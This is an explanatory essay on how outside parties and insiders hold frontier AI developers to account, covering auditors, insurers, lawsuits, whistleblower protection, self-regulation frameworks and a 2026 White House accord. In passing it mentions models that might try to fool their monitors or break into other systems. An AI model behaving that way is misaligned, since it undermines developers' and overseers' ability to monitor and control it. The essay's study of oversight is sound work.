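# Private actors and insiders as checks on AI developers, and the protection of whistleblowers

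## Who can hold an AI developer to account, and by what means?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They decide which dangers to test a new model for, run many of the tests themselves, and choose how much of the results to publish. Some governments have begun to regulate them, but much of the scrutiny they face comes from private parties: organisations that test models, auditors, business customers, insurers, investors, people who sue, and the developers' own staff. Private accountability means what these parties can demand of a developer and what they can do to it if its response is unsatisfactory.

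How well outsiders can hold a developer to account depends heavily on what they know. A developer knows far more about its models than anyone outside does, and most outsiders learn of a problem only if somebody tells them.

### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum the actor has to answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must give the forum information about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a blocked decision or a ruined reputation. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given official or agency is accountable, since people often use the word loosely, as a compliment.

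Bovens insists that being held to account differs from merely providing information because a sanction is possible, even if nobody ever applies one. The forum hearing the account need not impose the sanction itself. Audit offices and ombudsmen typically expose waste and leave any punishment to a parliament or a minister. So a party without the power to punish may still be useful, provided that its findings reach one that has it.

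Publishing information is not enough on this view. A developer that posts a long safety document has informed the public, but no particular reader has the job of examining it or the right to a reply. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same elements (request information, discuss it, sanction) to AI systems themselves. Here, the actor held to account is usually the company, because the company can lose a contract or pay a fine.

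### The information gap

What outsiders most obviously lack is information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad evidence review published in February 2026, notes that developers know things outsiders mostly do not, namely what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders cannot learn these things by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also have in-house models that are more capable than any they sell.

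Those in-house models are the hardest to see. When a company releases a model, users run into its faults and complain in public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces no such signals, and that disclosure duties apply mainly when a model is released externally. Using the public product would not tell anyone how long in-house models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, or whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the things outsiders would need to know about such models.

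*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much companies voluntarily disclose. It scored 13 developers out of 100, and the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team rewrote its indicators and added companies. But some of the decline came from developers withholding information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal if it wants to.

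Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement that developers publicly disclose alarming model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company that reveals how it divides its computing power may tip off rivals about its next model, and that details of its safeguards could help people evade them. They propose giving the public summaries and showing the sensitive parts to trusted third parties, whose judgment the public would then have to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal and notes that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors and potential acquirers.

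Trade secret law makes it hard to tell reasonable claims of secrecy from the rest. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Outsiders cannot check whether information meets this test without seeing it, and showing it to them could destroy the secret, so companies simply assert secrecy. In one New Jersey drink-driving case, experts who read a breathalyser's supposedly proprietary code found that it consisted mostly of general algorithms. Katyal's cases involve breathalysers, voting machines and police software, which are very different from frontier models, but a safety test record raises the same difficulty.

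### The parties and what each can do

| Party | What it can see | Whom it can tell | What it can do to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Models, sometimes before release, and documents the company shares | The company; the public, as far as its contract allows | Publish a bad finding; stop cooperating |
| Auditor | Records and staff, within an agreed scope | The board; the public, usually in summary | Refuse a clean report |
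| Customer | The product and the seller's answers | Other buyers, regulators | Buy elsewhere; claim under the contract |
| Insurer | Application forms, past claims | Few people outside the deal | Charge more, exclude AI harms, refuse cover |
| Investor | Financial reports, sometimes private briefings | The board, other shareholders | Sell, vote against directors, sue |
| Litigant | Its own injury; internal documents if a court orders them | The court and, through it, the public | Win damages or a court order |
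| Employee | The work itself, often only one corner of it | Managers, officials, the press, at differing risk | Very little directly: object, resign or report |

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety claims. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has given such groups early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Evaluators can also see quite a lot of unpublished information. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluator METR had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but the companies supply the access and the computing credits.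 Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Uninvited researchers are in a worse position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes terms of service that often prohibit safety research, leaving researchers at risk of a ban or a lawsuit.

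An auditor checks a company's conduct against a stated standard and reports whether it complied. Besides finding out what a model can do, as an evaluator might, an auditor can find out whether the company did what it promised. An auditor puts pressure on a company mainly by withholding a clean report, which works only if a customer, insurer or law requires one.

Business customers can switch to another developer, and a large one can write safety promises into its contract. But they have poor information for judging a developer's safety. Brundage and colleagues describe buyers choosing between assessments by the company, which has access to its own systems but also a conflict of interest, and assessments by outsiders, who are often free of that conflict but lack access.

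Insurers have a direct financial reason to find out how risky a developer is, and they can set premiums to match. Some have instead excluded AI harms from coverage altogether, because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic.

Investors can sell their shares or vote directors out, and large investors can get a meeting with the chief executive. But they mainly watch for things that affect the company's value, and they may not realize that a safety lapse does until it causes an accident.

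A litigant is anyone who brings a lawsuit, such as an injured user, a cheated customer or a shareholder. Litigants are the only outsiders who can get a court to compel a company to hand over documents. But they first have to know they have a case, and Katyal stresses that people harmed by an algorithm often don't. A lawyer challenging Facebook job advertisements that reached only men said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

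Employees already have inside information because they wrote the code, ran the test or sat in the meeting. But they depend on the company for their salary, and they have usually signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to share the company's confidential information.

### Whistleblowers and where they go

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The subject of the report and its recipient help distinguish whistleblowers from some similar figures.

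A leaker passes confidential information to anyone outside the company, for any reason. An employee who sends a rival the launch date of a new model is only a leaker, while one who sends a reporter evidence of a hidden danger is both a leaker and a whistleblower. An internal critic argues that the company is making a mistake, without alleging that anyone has done wrong or put people in danger. In AI, it can be hard to distinguish a critic from a whistleblower, because a disagreement about how much testing is enough can be a disagreement about danger. An auditor may uncover the same fact as a whistleblower, but finding it is the auditor's job, and the company has agreed to the search.

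Whistleblowers can report inside the company to a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. This is the least damaging route for everyone, since it can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone's reputation suffers. Katyal cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who recommends that employees start there and go outside the company if nobody responds. Lobel also observes that most people are reluctant to go to an outside agency.

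Government officials who receive a report may be able to demand records and impose penalties, and they can keep commercial secrets confidential. A disclosure to the press or the public reaches everyone, including the developer's rivals. Christopher Wylie, formerly of the data firm Cambridge Analytica, went public about the harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements, and his disclosure led to a series of federal inquiries. The law commonly treats these routes differently, so an employee who is protected when reporting something to an official may be dismissed for telling a reporter the same thing.

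### A skipped test, followed outward

In a hypothetical case, a developer's published safety policy promises that before every release it will test the final version of the model to see whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon. A week after a release, an engineer tidying up files finds no results for that test, although it is ticked off on the release checklist. In the document it published with the model, the company stated that it had completed all the testing its policy requires.

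Suppose an employee tells her manager that she can't find the results of a safety test that was marked as complete. Another team may have run the test and stored the results elsewhere, in which case the matter rightly ends there. But the manager may have marked the test as complete when nobody had run it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date, and here the person who gave in to that pressure would be the one receiving the complaint. If the manager replies that tests on an earlier version were good enough and takes the complaint no further, the board never hears about it.

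An outside evaluator also tested an early version of this model, a month before release, and published accurate findings about that version. It never saw the checklist and had no reason to ask for it. The engineer could write to the evaluator, but her nondisclosure agreement probably covers the checklist, and the evaluator's contract may give the company a say in what the evaluator publishes.

An auditor would be better placed, because auditors routinely compare policies with records. The auditor would ask for the test results and find none. But the company must first have hired an auditor and agreed to a scope that covers this test and this release. Even then, a yearly audit might not reach the file until ten months after the model went on sale.

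The customers believe the published document. A hospital group that uses the model could suspend its contract if it learned that a weapons test was missing, but it won't find out by using the model, because its staff only ask for drafts of discharge letters. When the insurer wrote the policy, it asked whether the developer follows its own safety procedures, and the developer said yes. The insurer will look again at renewal or after a claim. Shareholders don't know about the missing test either. US securities rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it judges the incident material to investors, but that rule doesn't apply here because nobody broke into the developer's systems.

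A lawsuit is hard to bring because the skipped test has not yet injured anyone. If somebody later used the model in an attack, the victims would have to trace the attack to the model, and the model's behaviour to the skipped test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this kind of tracing among the unsolved problems of AI liability, partly because full information about how companies manage risk is not public. A court could order the company to produce the checklist if the victims' lawyers knew to ask for it.

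Suppose the engineer goes to the government instead. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol may violate no existing law. Whether it does now depends more on where the company operates and how big it is. According to Merken and Scarcella, a new California law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their methods for assessing certain risks, including bioweapons, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. The company's statement that it completed its testing may be the bigger problem, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a company for inaccurate claims about safeguards. The engineer's report is therefore much stronger if she brings both the checklist and the published document, but to do that she has to copy a confidential file.

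A newspaper story would reach the hospital group, the insurer and the shareholders at the same time, and each could then use whatever leverage it has. The insider would probably have less legal protection than if she had gone to an official. The company could also answer that its test records are a trade secret and that the reporter has misread an internal form. Readers couldn't settle that dispute, so an auditor, a regulator or a court would still have to examine the records.

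## Why would private parties do work that regulators usually do?

Checking dangerous products is usually a regulator's job. A drug company has to show its trial results to a government agency before it can sell a new medicine, and nobody expects hospitals to rerun the trials. But in the case of the missing weapons test, most of the people the engineer could tell were private parties with limited powers. Legal scholars give different reasons for relying on private parties. Some think the state is unwilling to act, while others think it is willing but lacks the skill or staff, or can get more done through a company that already has leverage over the wrongdoer.

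### When the state does not act

Katyal turns to private parties because she saw a "near-complete absence of attention" to biased algorithms from the federal government. Her article recirculated in 2026, but it describes the United States of 2018. Private accountability is her second choice, as she admits that government intervention "would be much more effective".

She also gives a legal reason, which would still apply under a different government. US constitutional rights mostly protect people from the state, so a job applicant rejected by a company's software has no constitutional right to an explanation. Laws against discrimination do apply to companies, but they work poorly for algorithms. An employer can often defend software that disadvantages a protected group by showing a legitimate business reason for using it. An employer that adjusts its hiring software after seeing whom it rejects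 could also be accused of discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had discriminated against white firefighters who might have been promoted when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for fear that they would disadvantage minority candidates.

Trade secrecy makes it hard to bring a discrimination claim against a software company. To show that software discriminates, a claimant usually has to run data through it and compare the results for different groups. The company can refuse access by claiming the software is a trade secret, and Katyal finds that courts defer to such refusals too often. Some companies resist disclosure even when the law requires it. When North Carolina required makers of voting machines to deposit their source code with an approved agent, Diebold fought the rule in court and eventually left the state. Katyal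 objects that lawyers treat trade secrets and civil rights as separate subjects, so a rule meant to protect businesses from their rivals can decide whether a civil-rights claim can proceed.

Katyal's remedies work from inside the company. Codes of conduct give engineers a professional standard to point to when a manager asks for something dubious. The Association for Computing Machinery's principles, for example, call for keeping records of models and decisions so that someone can audit them later. But people who break a code rarely face serious consequences, and she thinks codes work best when regulators take part.

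An impact statement, an idea borrowed from environmental law, requires a company to record its reasoning. Before launch, the company would identify the groups a system might harm, estimate how errors would affect them, and explain why it chose this design over the alternatives. It would test the system again after launch. Katyal wants the person responsible for compliance to be separate from the programmers. The written record makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance later, but she acknowledges that without real commitment the statement can become "a mere procedural tool".

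Whistleblower protection is part of Katyal's answer to that danger. She points to the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US federal law that gives people immunity from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Officials and lawyers have duties of confidentiality, so the secret is kept from rivals. Katyal also cites figures that suggest employees are well placed to find wrongdoing. Their tips led to the initial detection of nearly 40 percent of fraud cases, against 16.5 percent for internal audits, though these figures cover only fraud that was detected. The immunity doesn't extend to disclosures to journalists, academics or watchdog groups, and a company might respond to it by letting fewer employees see sensitive information.

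The secrecy problem is almost the same for catastrophic risk as for discrimination, but the legal basis for reporting is weaker. Job discrimination is already illegal, so an employee who reports it can name the law she thinks the company broke. A developer that skips a safety test may have broken no law, in which case the 2016 immunity may not protect an employee who reports it.

The evidence of bias also differs from the evidence of catastrophic risk. A biased hiring system makes thousands of decisions, and someone with access to them can find the pattern, but a model that could help a terrorist might look ordinary until a terrorist uses it. Katyal's impact statement relies partly on testing a system in use and correcting it, which is a reasonable way to reduce bias but a poor way to prevent mass casualties. For catastrophic risk, nearly all the protection would have to come from checks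 before release and from insiders who know whether those checks took place.

### Gatekeepers and powerful customers

Even when the state is willing to act, punishing the wrongdoer may not work well enough. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit but might have prevented. A gatekeeper is a private party who can prevent misconduct by withholding cooperation that a company needs. For example, an accountant who refuses to certify false accounts can keep a company from using them to raise money. Unlike a whistleblower, a gatekeeper doesn't have to persuade anyone else to act.

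Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense only under fairly demanding conditions. The misconduct must be serious, ordinary penalties must be inadequate, and gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to intervene. They must also be able to stop the misconduct whatever the wrongdoer wants, which they can't do if the wrongdoer can easily find a more obliging gatekeeper. Finally, the law must be able to get them to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

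Frontier AI meets the condition about penalties, since no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and a fine it cannot pay adds no deterrence. The condition about alternatives is much harder to meet. An evaluator may have the information but lack leverage, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator can hire another, or none if no law requires an evaluation. The company that rents out the computing power for training has more leverage because it is harder to replace, but it has little reason to know whether anyone ran the weapons test. Liability could push this supplier to find out more, though it might also push careful evaluators out of the business.

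Gatekeepers may also do their job badly. US law requires employers to confirm their workers' immigration status, and *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* calls the effort to enlist them as gatekeepers a chronic failure. The article proposes giving others, such as victims and informants, an incentive to monitor whether gatekeepers comply. That may well help, but it adds another layer of monitors to a scheme meant to reduce the state's own monitoring.

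Another problem with auditors is that the companies they check are also their clients. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how US regulators have avoided this problem by requiring large companies to police their own suppliers and business partners. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered American Express to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP had to audit the operators of offshore platforms for environmental compliance. The large company writes a right of inspection into its contracts and puts pressure on partners that break the rules, ending the relationship as a last resort.

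A company that checks its suppliers has more leverage than an ordinary auditor, because the suppliers depend on its business. A call centre that loses American Express as a client may not survive. By contrast, when the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook in 2012 to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices, Facebook could hire another auditor if the first refused to sign.

In AI, this arrangement would most naturally make the developer the enforcer. A frontier developer can cut off a business that misuses its model, much as Facebook can cut off an app. It is less clear who could police the developer. A hospital group is too small a customer to have much leverage. A government department or a cloud company that resells the model might be large enough, but only if it would give up a leading model over a missing test.

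Van Loo worries instead that conscripted companies exercise public power with little public control. Regulators can create these duties without the consultation that normally precedes a new rule, and courts are unlikely to overturn them. If a developer had to decide which start-ups were safe enough to use its model, it could also be deciding which of its competitors survived. Van Loo considers the practice too new and too little studied to endorse.

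### Buying regulation from a licensed company

Perhaps the state wants to regulate AI directly but doesn't know how. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and agencies can't turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough, a problem they call the technical deficit. Leaving the job to industry creates a democratic deficit, because choices about acceptable risk then fall to people whom no voter can remove. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers that such a scheme would regulate.)

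Under one proposal, governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write rules, build monitoring tools and impose fines. Companies could choose their regulator and switch to another. This market is supposed to attract money and engineers into inventing better ways to regulate, much as the prospect of profit attracts them into building AI. Current proposals to license private auditors borrow from this idea.

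A company that can choose its own regulator might choose a lax one. To prevent this, private regulators should compete only on cost and efficiency, a rule that dates from the proposal's first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Each must meet the government's target to keep its licence. For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum accident rate, track accidents among the cars each private regulator oversees, and suspend any regulator whose cars exceed that rate.

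Hadfield and Clark also give an example closer to the missing test. In it, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group licenses companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group decides what counts as high confidence and revises its view as testing improves.

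This example is considerably weaker than the one about cars. A government can count crashes, but a careless red-teaming company and an excellent one could both go years without an attack on their records. The expert group would therefore have to judge their methods, which requires much of the technical skill that the proposal was meant to make up for. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to build this expertise. Judging a test is probably easier than inventing one, so the proposal would reduce the technical deficit but not eliminate it.

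The small number of frontier developers also weakens the case for private regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. With only a handful of frontier developers, the government would save little effort and might have more organisations to watch. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators.

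Private regulators would still be tempted to go easy on paying customers. Hadfield and Clark discuss two failures of this general kind, by the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and in the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They blame weak public supervision for both. The rating agencies faced neither liability for their errors nor formal government oversight, and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was badly underfunded.

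*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to study how a government should reward private regulators. It finds that paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour gives them little reason to invest in closer scrutiny, because AI companies learn to adjust their conduct to how closely they are watched. It proposes paying the regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. Someone would then have to discover what they missed, and if a checklist had been falsified, that would probably be an employee. The paper also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy up promising private regulators.

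Hadfield and Clark state that none of this would make a reluctant government regulate. If the government is unwilling to revoke licences, a private regulator risks little by pleasing its customers.

### Lawsuits, and the threat behind cooperation

A legislature can also let private parties enforce a law by giving injured people a right to sue. It makes suing worthwhile by letting them recover damages or legal fees. The reasoning is that agencies have limited staff and changing political leadership, while an injured person has a lasting interest in the case. The United States relies on such suits for work that many other countries leave to public agencies.

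Some wrongs have no individual victim who would sue. If a contractor sends the government false invoices, the loss falls on taxpayers as a whole, and the person who knows about it may be a bookkeeper with no injury of her own. A qui tam law lets her sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The share is meant to give her a reason to act on what she knows, though how well such rewards work in practice is an empirical question. The best-known qui tam law is the US False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government.

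A developer that won a government contract by lying about its safety tests might be open to such a suit, but telling the same lie to a private hospital group would not expose it to one unless a legislature passed a broader law. Recovery also depends on the government having lost money, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

The usual objection to private enforcement is that plaintiffs pursue the cases that pay. A public prosecutor can ignore a technical breach to work on something more dangerous, but a lawyer who works for a share of the damages has a strong incentive to pursue the breach if it would pay more.

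When a developer skips a safety test, there may be no injured person who can sue. A law that let people sue over the skipped test itself would avoid this problem, but a legislature would first have to require the test.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite observe that companies have mixed motives. A regulator that punishes every lapse makes well-meaning companies resentful and secretive, while one that trusts every company gets cheated. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend starting with persuasion and escalating only if it fails, first to warnings, then to fines, prosecution and the loss of a licence. Most cases should end in persuasion, because companies know the penalties will escalate if they don't cooperate.

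Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme gives private parties a large role. A company can write its own safety rules, which the regulator approves and enforces. The company's head of compliance must tell the regulator if management overrules a compliance decision. Public-interest groups would get the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations and the right to sue, so that a regulator that has grown too friendly with an industry can't quietly let a company off.

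The most severe penalties are the weak point of this approach. California's $1 million maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any developer it covers. A threat to close a developer would be more frightening, but officials might hesitate to carry it out if hospitals and government departments depended on its models. Escalation also depends on the regulator learning of small breaches before a large one occurs, which again requires somebody to report them.

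### Secrecy and leaks

In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, Bloch-Wehba (2023) sees whistleblowing as a product of corporate secrecy. Lawmakers, regulators and the public come to depend on leaks, and insiders' disclosures have led to congressional hearings and new bills.

Relying on insiders is a haphazard way to learn about an industry. The public finds out only what one insider happened to see and was willing to risk a job to reveal. Another team may have skipped a more important test, but if everyone on it is loyal or frightened, nobody outside hears about it. When someone does speak up, the company can decide whether and how to respond, and outsiders can do little to check its answer. Bloch-Wehba adds that the law often allows companies to retaliate against internal critics and leakers. She wants regulation of the industry to include both broader protection for whistleblowers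 and rules that require systematic disclosure.

Van Loo points out in *A Public Calling for Private Employees* that many corporate employees already do work much like that of agency staff, often within compliance systems that agencies helped shape. But these employees tend to face corporate pressure alone. A government inspector who finds that a test is missing has her agency's support, while a company engineer who finds the same thing may work for the manager who recorded the test as done.

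Disclosure rules and whistleblowers can make each other more useful. The engineer's checklist, for example, is damning mainly because it contradicts a published statement. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* proposes combining the two because, it argues, outsiders can't see how a company organises itself to manage risk, even under the European Union's data protection law.

Some secrets deserve protection, and legal scholars have built a test for identifying which algorithmic secrets do. It draws on what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests, like an estate agent who prefers a quick sale to a good price. The scholars treat companies that make important decisions by algorithm as, to some degree, agents of the public. Such companies usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game the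 system or that rivals would copy it. These claims may be true, but they may also be a convenient way to hide a bad system.

Under the test, there is a presumption in favour of disclosure when a system makes one kind of error much more often than another, or when its errors fall much more heavily on some groups than others. The company can try to rebut that presumption. Suppose a bank's software rejects many reliable borrowers but hardly ever approves an unreliable one. These errors do little harm to the bank and a great deal to the rejected applicants, and secrecy may be protecting that arrangement. Disclosure can also be partial or restricted to certain people, so even a genuine trade secret seldom justifies complete secrecy.

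Catastrophes are too rare to leave a record of errors, but secrets can still be judged by who benefits from them. Keeping weaknesses in a model's safeguards secret protects the public from attackers. A company that hides its failure to run a promised test mainly protects itself. Companies have good reason to hide plans for their next model from rivals, but that doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator who can keep them confidential.

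### When companies decide what compliance means

All these theories assume that somebody can tell whether a company has complied. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found reasons to doubt this when she studied how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned job discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed equal-opportunity officers and set up grievance procedures. Some of these measures helped and others changed very little, but over the following decades judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations that a law governs help to determine what it means.

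Edelman and her colleagues also found that companies' internal complaint handlers tended to recast discrimination complaints as personality clashes or poor management. Handlers at an AI company could easily recast a report about a missing safety test as a disagreement about engineering priorities.

Katyal also uses the word "endogeneity", but to describe the hope that companies' own procedures and staff might advance civil rights. Edelman's findings cast serious doubt on that hope, at least for codes and impact statements. Frontier safety is, if anything, less clearly defined than job discrimination was in 1964. Nobody has settled how much testing is enough, and a judge or legislator looking for a standard may well borrow one from the developers' published policies.

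In regulatory markets the government sets the outcome, which offers protection only to the extent that the outcome can be measured. Where nobody can measure it, as with bioweapons, the private regulators' usual methods could gradually become the definition of "high confidence". Gatekeepers facing a lawsuit would likewise point to what other gatekeepers do, and a large customer might settle for an annual questionnaire filled in by its supplier. Lawsuits would not easily solve this problem, since Edelman observed the deference in courts. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal does at least involve outside groups when the company writes its rules.

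As insiders, whistleblowers have the advantage of being able to report when a company doesn't follow its written procedures. They lose much of that advantage if judges treat the existence of a hotline as proof that the company acts on complaints.

### Which theories need a regulator?

Some private checks work without any regulator. In a review of Van Loo's article, the legal scholarship site Jotwell gives the examples of banks that monitor borrowers to protect their collateral and insurers that monitor policyholders to avoid paying claims. Voluntary codes of conduct are another example. These checks can replace public regulation where a danger threatens the private party's own money or reputation, but they are much less reliable when most of the harm would fall on strangers.

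Katyal turns to private accountability because the state has failed to act, but her whistleblower remedy still relies on the state. It needs a statute to grant the immunity, a law that the company may have broken, and an official or lawyer to receive the report.

Gatekeeper liability and private lawsuits need legislation or court-made rules, and courts to apply them, but they don't need a specialist agency. They could replace inspectors to some extent, but not a public decision about what developers owe to other people.

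The remaining schemes assume a working regulator. American Express polices call centres because an agency ordered it to. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators need a government that can take away their licences, and Ayres and Braithwaite's persuasion depends on the threat of penalties. Bloch-Wehba's whistleblowers can act without a regulator by leaking to the press, but she considers leaks a poor substitute for disclosure rules. In a country with no AI law, the engineer could still give her file to a reporter, but the company could ignore the story.

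## Do voluntary commitments and internal reporting channels bind a company?

Where no law requires a safety test, a developer can still promise to run one. Self-regulation means companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. For frontier developers, it usually has four parts. The company publishes a safety framework setting out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if a test goes badly. A board or board committee makes sure managers follow the framework. Employees who see a breach can report it through an internal channel. If the breach becomes public, the company's reputation suffers, and it may lose customers and recruits.

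If this had worked at the company that skipped its weapons test, the engineer would have reported the missing results, the report would have reached the committee, and the company would have run the test. No one outside the company would have needed to act or know about the problem.

A developer can change most of these arrangements by itself. It can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Its directors decide what a committee does and who sits on it, and its managers choose who runs the reporting channel. It can't dictate its reputation, but it strongly influences what outsiders find out.

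California has made it somewhat harder for developers to ignore their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that the state can fine a large frontier developer for violating its framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can still withdraw a commitment, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification.

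### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score in the group on every criterion would have reached 54 percent. SaferAI researchers also helped write the standard behind the criteria, and that standard is demanding for a young field, so the absolute scores probably matter less than what the frameworks lacked.

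The companies' frameworks often lack commitments definite enough to break. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and they don't make clear who makes the final decision. If a company promises to consider a pause and then carries on, outsiders can hardly show that it broke its word. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaching a framework. Some companies have also weakened their commitments when revising them. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

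The frameworks are also weak on internal checks. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The study counts speaking up as part of risk culture, which contributes to its governance score. The median governance score was 20 percent.

A governance score of this kind measures whether a company has made a commitment in writing. It does not measure the quality of the commitment or whether the company keeps it. A developer could score well for promising to protect staff who speak up, then dismiss an employee who relied on the promise. The scores are still useful to outsiders, because an employee can't hold a company to a commitment it never made.

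### The White House accord

In September 2026 the US government asked for more of these internal checks, but it asked companies to adopt them voluntarily. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

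1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

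This design is sensible on paper. The second commitment, for example, is close to the internal audit function that most of the 12 frameworks lacked. However, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord leaves unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply. The Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, but a company that openly missed the deadline would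 face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

An angry president could be a real deterrent for companies that want government contracts and export licences. But that depends on the mood and interests of one administration, and on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" AI's growth.

The original accord had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed some with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

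| Area | What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of 2026 |
| Outside check | Appoint an auditor | End of 2026 |
| Technical controls | Say publicly how and when it will introduce them | End of 2026 |
| Standards | Adopt minimum requirements for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Board | Try to convene independent directors to examine whether it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

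Dates make the accord easier to check, since reporters can ask in January who the auditors are. But the commitments are still loose. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may still be writing its standards when its auditor arrives.

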